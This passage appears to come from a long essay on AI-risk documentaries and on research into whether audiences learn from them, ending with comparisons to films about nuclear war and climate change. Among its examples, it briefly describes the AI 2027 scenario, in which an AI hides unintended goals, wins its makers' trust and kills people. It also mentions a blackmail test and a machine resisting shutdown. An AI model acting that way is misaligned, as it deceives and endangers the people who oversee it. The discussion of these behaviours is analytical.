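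Some of those people already knew the argument. MIRI had urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, take friends and even book whole cinemas, and had said it might help with the cost. The Center for Humane Technology, three of whose co-founders appear in the film, has also built a campaign around it. Because of this promotion, ticket sales are a poor measure of how many newcomers the film reached.

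By mid-September *The AI Doc* was on Netflix. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. But the film isn't among the ten most-watched English-language films in Netflix's worldwide list for 14 to 20 September, reprinted in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). *Shrek* was tenth with 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had at most that many that week. A documentary can find an audience slowly, through schools and discussion groups, but this one had not yet been seen by most people.

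### *Ghost in the Machine* and the history of AI

Bender also appears in Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), and she likes this one. It premiered at Sundance a day before Roher's film. Both directors began by trying an image or video generator. Roher was terrified and impressed by what it could do, while Veatch found that hers produced racist and sexist pictures and that the company didn't want to discuss it.

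*"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026) describes how Veatch uses archives to trace machine learning back to Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics and a eugenicist who wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children. She shows William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and brought the silicon business to California, proposing on television to pay people to be sterilised. She also shows the computer scientist John McCarthy explaining that he and his colleagues came up with the name "artificial intelligence" partly to describe their work to potential funders. More than 30 experts connect this history with today's industry, including its pollution and poorly paid workers.

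This part of the film does well on factual accuracy. Pearson was a professor of eugenics in London, and the methods he developed to study heredity are still in use. McCarthy and three colleagues used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal. It is less obvious how much follows from this history. Medical researchers use Pearson's correlation coefficient to test vaccines, and its origin doesn't make the vaccines less effective. The history is more useful for explaining why Silicon Valley talks about intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of, and why its products so often reproduce old prejudices.

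One reviewer wrote that *Ghost in the Machine* was already behind the times. Muldowney and Bender answer that "historical contextualization does not expire", and they are plainly right about the film's material on Pearson and Shockley. But claims about what AI can do can become outdated. Adams concludes from the film that AI was purely theoretical in McCarthy's day, still is, and is now "nothing more than a marketing tagline". If Veatch wants viewers to believe this, her film was out of date when it opened and looked worse by the summer. Someone who had learned from it that AI was mostly salesmanship would be badly prepared for the news in July that AI had broken into a computer network.

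Veatch uses some AI-generated pictures as illustrations. She found that viewers couldn't tell them from genuine footage, a problem most documentary makers haven't had to think about, and solved it by adding labels in the corner to show which were AI and which were not. The film is now on the YouTube channel of the American public broadcaster PBS, according to the film's website, Ghost in the Machine (2026).

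### Researchers at work

Greg Kohs directed the two documentaries that show the most about how AI research happens, both of which are about Google DeepMind. *AlphaGo* (2017) follows the team whose program beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. *The Thinking Game* (2024) follows Hassabis and his colleagues for several years as they develop AlphaFold.

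*AlphaGo* explains the mechanism only in outline. The program learned from games between strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. But Kohs shows how little its makers could tell about why it played as it did, which most explanations leave out. In the second game the program played a move that commentators took for a mistake. The team checked and found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. The move turned out to be superb. In the fourth game Lee found a brilliant reply, and the program, which had estimated that it was ahead, began to play badly. Its makers, watching the screens, couldn't immediately say what had gone wrong.

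*The Thinking Game* better shows how slow research is. Every two years, biologists hold a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind came first in 2018, but its scientists were disappointed because even the world's best predictions were too inaccurate for most biologists to use. They rebuilt the system and returned in 2020 with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to what laboratory measurements can achieve. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The film doesn't tell the story of a lone genius, although Kohs concentrates much more on Hassabis than on the biologists who supplied the data.

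Kohs was filming contests, each with a date, a score and a result, so he could give both films an ending without distorting the truth. Most AI research has no such clear measure of success, and success in safety research is especially hard to measure. A team that spends a year looking for hidden goals in a model and finds none can't tell whether it has succeeded. No film crew has found a way to make that exciting, so audiences mainly see research that ends in celebration.

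Kohs also needed DeepMind's permission to film. He could show a failure in 2018 partly because everyone knew that success had followed. Only a small part of *The Thinking Game* covers the danger from AI, and DeepMind has put both films on its YouTube channel, where they are good publicity. None of this makes what Kohs filmed untrue, but a company can refuse access to a project that is going badly or that it would prefer not to discuss, and viewers have no way of knowing what was left out.

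### *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered in New York in June 2026, also relies on insiders. The Tribeca Festival's programme note describes it as a history of AI "told by the people who built it", and its main witnesses are Geoffrey Hinton and Hassabis. Viewers learn in the last moments that Holt got the title by asking an AI to suggest something catchy for a documentary about AI and people's concerns about it (New York Theater, *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About, at Tribeca Festival*, 2026).

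Holt shows a clip of HAL from *2001*, then has Hinton ask how many cases anyone knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton has elsewhere given an exception himself, a baby who controls its mother. The question is memorable, but like the South Korean engineer's remark to Anthropic, it doesn't explain why a machine would pursue anything that people had to stop. The anthill and coffee examples in *The AI Doc* explain more in about the same time.

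According to TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* (2026), Holt spends almost no time on the benefits of AI and little on what exactly might happen next. The reviewer admires this as a deliberate warning, and it works as one, but it tells viewers very little about how strong the evidence is. The most honest moment on that subject may be when Hinton, asked whether everyone is doomed, says he really doesn't know, and that when he feels slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast". In *Tribeca Film Festival 2026*, the critic Hayes (2026) found the history useful and Hinton illuminating, but had heard the warnings before.

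### Access, editing and delay

Directors who want to interview the heads of AI companies have little to bargain with. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, two of the five people whom *The AI Doc* presents as holding the power, don't appear in it. Silverstein says that both declined, while Mowshowitz says Musk agreed and then became too busy. The three who did agree were asked easy questions. Mowshowitz defends this by arguing that Roher doesn't know enough to cross-examine them and that friendly questions got franker answers. That may be true, but Roher could have brought along someone who did know enough.

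Muldowney and Bender cite a report in Variety that the publicity teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by the film, and they think this destroys its credibility. The publicists' reaction is a bad sign, but it isn't proof, because MIRI, which wants those companies to stop their main work, was also pleased with the film. A better check would be whether the companies could approve the cut, see questions in advance or withdraw an interview. Film-makers rarely publish such terms, and viewers would learn a lot if they put them in the credits.

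People who agree to an interview give up control as well. Bender took part because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the public discussion and inform his audience, but she believes he did something else. She and Muldowney also noticed that Roher presents the third round of interviews as a new attempt to find balance after hearing from the doomers and the boosters, though many of the clips come from interviews used earlier in the film. Documentary editors often rearrange footage, but here it affects accuracy because Roher offers his change of mind as the film's main evidence that a reasonable person can end up hopeful. If the conversations didn't happen in that order, the account of how he became hopeful was partly invented in editing.

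Even a perfectly edited film about AI goes out of date. One of the interviewees in *The AI Doc* warns Roher that any examples he includes will look clumsy by the time the film comes out, and Nonfics' reviewer agrees that they do. TheWrap's reviewer noticed that the film was made too early to mention the sexual images of real people that Musk's chatbot Grok had begun producing. Text dates quickly too. MIRI's guide to the film, published in March, described AI as still worse than the smartest humans at pioneering scientific research, and in September OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem. But MIRI can quickly correct a web page, whereas people who watched *The AI Doc* on Netflix in September saw a film that its makers had finished by January.

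The documentaries' explanations have held up better than their examples. Nothing in 2026 made the anthill comparison obsolete, but the July incident would have given Ladish a stronger example than blackmail at a fictional company. The ending of Roher's *The AI Doc* (2026) has held up less well, at least for him. In October he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

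## Do people learn anything from being shown the case for AI risk?

People who hear the case that AI could end humanity usually become somewhat more worried, but researchers have hardly ever tested whether they understand it better. A survey can measure persuasion by asking for the same opinion before and after. Testing understanding takes questions with right answers, such as why a machine might resist its makers or where a critic would attack the argument. A frightening headline can persuade people who don't understand the argument at all, and Thorstad rejects the argument despite understanding it very well.

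### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for instance that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

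Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

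The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median had to rise by 20 points if it rose at all. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
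|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups gave similar estimates when they arrived, but by the end, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher ones. Newcomers had just heard a practised speaker make arguments that were mostly new to them, and had an hour to think of objections. The experts presumably knew both the arguments and the objections already. Only two of them changed their answers, which is too few to interpret.

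Newcomers also had the most to learn, so the same pattern could reflect real learning. The survey included no knowledge questions, so it can't show whether it does. Someone who left at 70% might have been able to explain instrumental convergence, or might just have found Soares convincing.

People also became more confident in their estimates, moving from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who had heard only a little gained the most (0.8 points). People who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But experiments with physics students have shown that people can gain confidence without learning anything.

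The audience was also unusually worried about AI before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of what this audience initially gave. 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The speaker and the moderator ran the survey, so some people may have wanted to be polite, though their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

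### Older studies of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, ran two similar studies soon after ChatGPT came out. In December 2022, ten groups of 50 people from the United States and the Netherlands each read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. One of the videos was by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

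The researchers also asked people to list the three most likely causes of extinction, before and after. They counted someone as more aware if AI entered or moved up their list, and on average 40% of people met that standard. The standard is low, because someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction needs only to remember the topic to put AI on the list.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items. An essay in *Time* by Yudkowsky, calling for AI development to be shut down, raised the average estimate by 11 points. A Fox News clip about the White House's response to such concerns raised it by about eight, roughly as much as an item from *The Economist*. The clip presumably explained far less of the argument than Yudkowsky's essay did, so some viewers may have raised their estimates simply because they saw important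 people discussing the subject. To its credit, the organisation also reported that a *Time* article co-written by its own director had one of the smallest effects, at about four points.

Neither study had a comparison group. Some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear, and nobody checked whether it lasted. The more useful finding today is what people said before they saw anything. In December 2022 about 6.9% named AI among their three likeliest causes of extinction, and four months later 12.3% did. (The write-up calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.)

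### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

The Royal Society worries that implausible machines in films could overshadow the problems AI already causes. That worry applies equally to news about extinction from AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They ran half of one experiment in Britain and the rest in the United States.

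Three groups of participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group saw none. One group saw only headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, another only headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only good news. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the writing style was much the same for all three groups.

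Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the largest experiment, every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophes, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and well within what chance would produce. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69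 hypotheses in advance, so a stray result or two is to be expected.

Hoes called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was not hoping to vindicate the people who share it. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the finding in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* but objects to the phrase.

Critics who talk about distraction often mean that ministers, editors and research funders have limited time and money, which the experiments can't test by showing five headlines to members of the public. Five headlines also can't explain why an AI would want anything its makers didn't intend. People raised their ratings anyway, which shows that their opinions can change after they hear very little of the argument.

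### Do they move people to act?

Campaigners for new laws need voters who care enough to act. Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking about extinction won't make people care that much. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand protection from AI's risks, catastrophic ones included, so they are criticising a tactic their own side uses.

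The paper gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes enormous, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. It recommends talking about jobs and children instead, in the hope that people who care about those will support rules that also reduce the larger risks.

Its main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

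This is fairly good evidence of which messages Americans prefer when they see them side by side, but much weaker evidence of what would make them act, because no participants signed a petition or called a politician. The method also only ranks themes against each other, so one would have come last even if all six worked well. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single line can change a theme's score. The mental health theme would have scored about average without one unpopular line about an AI therapist. The winning theme also has a weakness, because people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the issue with politics.

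Fear of death explains the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, and focus group discussions about children turned to teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If people were mainly avoiding thoughts of death, both themes should have done badly. The theory behind the claim also has weaker support than the paper suggests. In the Many Labs 4 project, researchers at 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of its classic findings and failed.

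Personal connection is a better explanation. The paper's search data show almost no interest in "AI extinction" at any time, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported a teenager's suicide. A newer set of experiments, *The As-If Machine* (2026), supports part of the idea. Participants used an AI tool to imagine how a distant problem might reach their own lives. The two problems, science funding and satellite security, were unrelated to AI risk. Both felt closer to these participants than to people who had read an expert's account, by a little over a third of a standard deviation (the usual unit for how widely answers vary). Opinions on policy shifted by 0.54 of a standard deviation for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

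Making a risk personal may well get people's attention, but it doesn't teach them about misalignment. A campaign about jobs could succeed completely by Seismic's standards and still leave its supporters with no idea why anyone thinks AI could escape human control.

### What have viewers of the documentaries learned?

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests what people know before and after watching *The AI Doc* or any other recent documentary about AI. The film has had many reviews and discussions, such as a panel at Dartmouth in May, but these record what critics and panellists thought of it.

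Researchers rarely test audiences' knowledge after other science documentaries either. *Beyond the Lens* (2025) looked for the films' effects by classifying sentences in Amazon reviews, and the most common kind, at 37%, expressed a positive attitude to the film. A viewer who calls a documentary eye-opening may still be unable to say what it explained. Similarly, *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports that students rated their own knowledge of AI clearly higher after one-day workshops on AI and its safety. Those ratings show that the students felt better informed, but they don't measure what the students learned.

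*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* is the closest thing to a proper test. Allison Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model produces text. Everyone then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

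People who watched the machine video, a short lesson on how models work, gave about the same ratings of whether models have minds as people who watched nothing. The companion video made people more likely to credit models with thoughts and emotions. Whichever of the three videos they watched, viewers were more confident in their ratings than people who watched nothing.

The machine video did make viewers less likely to rely on contradictory answers from an AI system. In a second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from an invented AI system whose answers sometimes contradicted themselves. In one answer, it said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then said that diving there was completely banned. Relying less on such answers is a better sign of understanding than confidence is, because viewers had to apply what they had learned to something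 new.

Students may learn more by training a model than by watching a video about one. For *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 first-year computing students in Finland train a tiny language model in a web browser. The model first produces random characters and within minutes writes something like English. Before and after the exercise, the students explained in their own words why language models sometimes write nonsense. Mentions of failed web searches or bad translation fell from 37 to 10, and the share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

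The study had no comparison group, and most students still didn't mention the training data. Some may also have taken the lesson too literally. Many wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short, which explains a toy model's mistakes but is a poor explanation for those of a chatbot trained on trillions of words.

### Why a clear explanation can fail

The best evidence on how to teach with video comes from physics. Derek Muller, then a doctoral student at the University of Sydney, made four short videos about Newton's first two laws of motion, and first-year students each watched one, chosen at random. In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues report the results for 364 students, who answered the same 26 questions before and after watching.

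| Video | Length (min:sec) | Average gain, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Plain explanation with extra interesting facts | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Explanation that states common misconceptions and refutes them | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Conversation in which a tutor corrects a student's misconceptions | 11:22 | 4.77 |

All four videos contained the same correct physics. The video with extra facts was as long as the conversation, but viewers learned about half as much from it, so the conversation's advantage didn't come from extra time on the subject.

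One example was a ball thrown into the air by a juggler. Once the ball has left the hand, the only force on it (ignoring air resistance) is gravity, as the plain video correctly states. Many students think the hand gives the ball an upward force that travels with it and gradually runs out. When these students watch the video, they hear familiar words such as "force" and "gravity", see a ball go up and come down, and conclude that the video confirms what they already thought.

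Muller and Sharma (2012), in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, call this "a false sense of knowing", and found that it limits how hard students try. In the experiments that Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008), in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*, describe, students who watched the conversation reported more mental effort and scored higher than those who watched a lecture. They didn't enjoy the clarity, because they didn't notice any. In a talk that VoiceTube has transcribed, Muller says that students most often called the conversation confusing. The plain videos had the opposite effect. According to *Khan Academy and the Effectiveness of Science Videos* (2011), students like such videos and grow more confident in their answers, but tests show that they have learned nothing. (The experiment with 364 students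 did find a small gain.)

This is why the rise in confidence at Harvard says so little about what the audience learned.

The physics students took the second test immediately after watching the video, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. The analysis excluded almost half of the original 678 students, mostly because they hadn't finished or had watched more than one video. Muller and colleagues also cite research which found that some readers take a misconception as confirmed if the text's refutation isn't blunt enough.

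The method is also harder to apply to AI risk because AI researchers disagree about extinction, whereas physicists agree about the ball. A video that treated doubt about extinction as a misconception would be persuasion presented as teaching. A film-maker can still refute mistakes about the argument itself, such as the belief that it requires a conscious machine. A sceptic should be as willing as anyone else to say that this belief is false.

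### A conversation about the database

Muller's method would be well suited to correcting the belief that a chatbot finds its answers in a database, which was the most popular choice in Searchlight's poll. A plain video would say that the model learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to predict the next word. A viewer who already believes the chatbot uses a database could easily take "learned from text" to mean "stored the text", and come away more confident in that belief.

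In Muller's version, two people sit at a computer with the chatbot's web search turned off. One says the chatbot obviously looks things up, because it knows the capital of Peru. The other asks it for a birthday poem about a tortoise called Kevin who is afraid of lettuce, then wonders aloud which record the poem came from. The first person suggests that the chatbot stuck together lines from other poems. They search the web for the lines and can't find them, and when they repeat the request they get a different poem.

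Next they ask the chatbot about a village historian who never existed, and it gives the title of a book. (Newer models often answer "I don't know", so the film-makers might have to try several.) A database with no entry for the historian would return nothing, but a system that produces likely words can produce a plausible title. The second person explains prediction only after the first has seen an answer that a database can't account for.

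The scene should end with the web search turned back on, because otherwise viewers who have seen a chatbot list its sources will think the film is wrong.

To find out whether the film worked, the film-makers would need to ask about situations it didn't show, as 14 of Muller's 26 questions did. They could ask why a chatbot with no web access might cite a court case that never happened, and offer "its database contains an error" as one of the wrong answers.

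Suzy Shepherd's film *Writing Doom* already has this structure. Its television writers voice common misconceptions about AI risk, and a newcomer corrects them. The film had about half a million views on YouTube by autumn 2025 and would be well suited to a test like Muller's.

### Long videos online

Online videos probably reach more people with the case for AI risk than documentaries in cinemas do. *The AI Doc* sold a little over 100,000 tickets in its first two weeks, which comes to about 11 million minutes of viewing if everyone stayed to the end. Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade, had accumulated roughly 32 million minutes by September 2025, according to an estimate by Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

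The most prominent recent example is *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video that drew millions of views. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, released it in July 2025. The video retells *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI acquires goals its makers didn't intend, hides them, wins its makers' trust, and kills people in 2030 because they are in its way.

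This presents the argument better than almost any feature film. It includes all four links, and the machine neither becomes conscious nor hates anyone. It is weaker on evidence. Each detail in a month-by-month story makes it more vivid but also makes the whole story less likely to come true. Even at publication, some of the scenario's writers expected events to take longer than its title suggests. A viewer who remembers the story but forgets that it is one possible future will overestimate how much anyone knows.

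Online viewers also leave early. Chen and Abramovitch assume that people watch a third of a video on average, so if a film-maker saves the objections for the last ten minutes, few of the people who heard the argument will hear them.

#### What a minute of attention costs

Chen and Abramovitch, who are involved with Manifund, a funder of such videos, wanted to know which channels give donors the most for their money. They multiply a video's views by its length and by the average share of it that people watch, then divide by its cost. AI in Context spent $126,000 on its video, including staff time. If a half-hour video at that cost had a million views, and people watched a third of it on average, each dollar would buy about 79 minutes of viewing.

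Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, written when Mox was recruiting video makers, gives an average of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar for the field as a whole. By comparison, Chen and Abramovitch calculate that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight minutes per dollar, and that paying people the world's average income to watch would buy ten.

They then adjust the minutes for quality and conclude that good channels deliver 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. These figures deserve much less trust, because the adjustment multiplies the minutes by three scores that Abramovitch chose himself. The scores rate how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys an important message, and how closely the message matches the donor's own values. He invites readers to substitute their own scores.

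The third score rewards persuasion directly. It runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to −1, for the opposite message. A donor who disagrees with Thorstad's objections could therefore give a negative score to a video that explained them accurately, however much its viewers learned.

Some of the data were also wrong. One video maker replied that the estimate understated the viewing time for his short videos by a factor of about ten, and that correct figures would raise his score from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. He also pointed out that the estimate credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, when most of those were for other videos on the same channel, including the ones about slaughterbots. He doubted that people watch a third of a podcast, since they watch only about 12% of his most popular ones.

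Better data wouldn't fix the underlying problem of what to measure. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. Martin Percy makes the more basic objection that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds, so the estimate measures the cost of a view but not the video's effectiveness.

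Testing this would be cheap. Allison Chen's team paid its participants $15 an hour. At that rate, it would cost $4,500 plus fees for 400 people to each spend 45 minutes watching either the AI in Context video or something unrelated, then answering knowledge questions. That is less than 4% of what the video cost to make. One question could be why a machine with no feelings might still try to stop people from switching it off.

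## What happened when films took on nuclear war and climate change?

Researchers have studied the audiences of films about nuclear war and climate change much more closely than those of films about AI. *The Day After* (1983) showed Americans a nuclear attack on Kansas, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed New York freezing over, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) presented Al Gore's lecture on global warming. All three got people thinking about a danger but did less to change what they wanted done about it. Where researchers followed up later, much of the effect had faded.

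### *The Day After*

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Missiles destroy Kansas City, and the survivors around the nearby town of Lawrence run short of food and medicine and sicken from radiation. Viewers never learn who started the war. About 100 million people watched, the largest audience a television film had ever had, according to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*

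Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze wanted the United States and the Soviet Union both to stop adding weapons, and one campaigner boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Reagan's officials had been telling people that they could survive a nuclear war, and one said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Conservatives feared that the film would cause hysteria. Counsellors stood by to take calls from distraught viewers, but Overpeck reports that the hotlines stayed largely silent.

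For *Before and After "The Day After"*, William Adams and colleagues (1984) interviewed 510 people by telephone before the film and 418 afterwards, on the evening of the broadcast. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze didn't change, and neither did opinions on how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be. The one clear shift helped Reagan. When asked whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democrat running for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, 47% refused to pick either man before the film and 58% refused afterwards.

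*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. That term may be too strong, because declining to blame Reagan isn't the same as supporting him. Reagan's secretary of state also appeared on ABC straight after the film to defend the government's policy, so some of the people interviewed late that evening may have been reacting to that appearance.

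In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of *The Day After*. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned a group of people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Some of their conclusions conflict with Fiske's.

| What researchers asked about | What happened after the broadcast |
|---|---|
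| How much people thought about nuclear war | It rose among viewers and non-viewers, then faded within weeks |
| Shelters, food, medical care and survival after an attack | People became more pessimistic |
| Arms control and defence spending | No change |
| Whether their own political action could help prevent war | No change according to Fiske, a fall according to Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Plans to take part in anti-nuclear activities | More people had them, especially viewers |

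The second row comes closest to showing learning. Most people already expected a nuclear war to destroy everything, so their answers to a general question about how bad it would be had little room to change. Their answers to questions about hospitals and food did change, and young people and those with little political experience were the most likely to say that they had learned a lot. They now had a more detailed understanding of a war they already feared.

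Non-viewers changed too, which suggests that weeks of magazine covers and arguments caused much of the change. The last row may be unreliable, since people can easily tell an interviewer that they intend to do something and then not do it. Fiske found that people who contacted anti-nuclear groups after the film mostly wanted information.

Opinions on policy hardly moved, partly because 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. Fear of nuclear war was also probably past its peak, since Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, cites surveys in which expectations of a nuclear war were highest in 1982. The film also left the policy question open. Someone who believes that nuclear war would be horrible can conclude either that both countries should have fewer weapons or that the United States needs enough of them to deter an attack. A television news programme followed two families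 who disagreed about disarmament, and both kept their opinions after watching the film.

In a study of 63 undergraduates, Steyaert (1985) found that viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, but most of the other studies, several of them much larger, found no such change.

### The viewer in the White House

Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) connects the film with what historians call Reagan's reversal, his turn from confronting the Soviet Union to negotiating with it. In *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, Lowry writes that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War".

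The rest of the diary entry makes this less certain. As Mental Floss quotes it, Reagan concluded that the United States must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure that no nuclear war ever happened, a view that already guided his policy. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead and put new missiles in Europe.

Reagan had other reasons to be alarmed in the autumn of 1983. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in November the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. The treaty that people often credit to *The Day After* came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has also denied the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty.

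So there is good evidence that the film upset the president, but only circumstantial evidence that it changed what he did. If it did help end the Cold War, it did so through its effect on one viewer, which no survey of the public could have detected.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* begins with a respectable scientific idea, that melting ice could slow a current that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Near Greenland the water cools, grows denser and sinks, which helps keep the current moving. Melting ice adds fresh water, which is lighter than salt water, so enough of it could weaken the sinking.

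In *The Day After Tomorrow*, the North Atlantic Current fails and a new ice age arrives within days. Giant storms pull freezing air down from high in the atmosphere, and a scientist says it falls too fast to warm up. In reality, sinking air warms however fast it falls, because the rising pressure compresses it.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale's programme on climate change communication, ran a national US survey comparing people who had seen the film with people who hadn't. About half of the viewers said it had made them more worried about global warming, and hardly any said it had made them less worried. Among viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers also thought disasters such as flooded cities and food shortages were more likely than non-viewers did.

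Leiserowitz also tested how people think the climate changes, which few studies of films attempt. He showed them drawings of a ball on ground of various shapes. In one, each push moves the ball a little further. In another, the ball rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over an edge. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to choose the drawing with the edge. Many climate scientists would accept that picture for parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets. The film's physics was absurd and its timing was even less realistic, but its viewers were more likely to hold a defensible general idea of how the climate changes.

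The viewers had also chosen to buy a ticket, however. Suppose the film changed nobody's mind, 72% of all adults were concerned beforehand, and concerned people were twice as likely to go. If a tenth of adults went, about 84% of viewers and 71% of everyone else would be concerned, which is almost exactly the gap in the survey. Leiserowitz adjusted for characteristics such as age and politics, but people of the same age and party can differ in how much they care about the climate, and those who care more may be more likely to go. The viewers' own reports of extra worry are some evidence that the film had a real effect, though people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

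British researchers avoided part of this problem by surveying cinema-goers before and after the film. Howell notes in a review of the research that the British and American studies both found increased concern. But one of the British teams, led by Thomas Lowe, also found that viewers thought extreme events were less likely to result from climate change after seeing the film, and that they had trouble telling the science from the fiction. Perhaps the disaster on screen was so extreme that a milder one seemed fictional too.

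This result gives some support to the worry that killer robots make the danger from AI look silly. A film can raise concern about a subject and still make the researchers' actual claim less believable.

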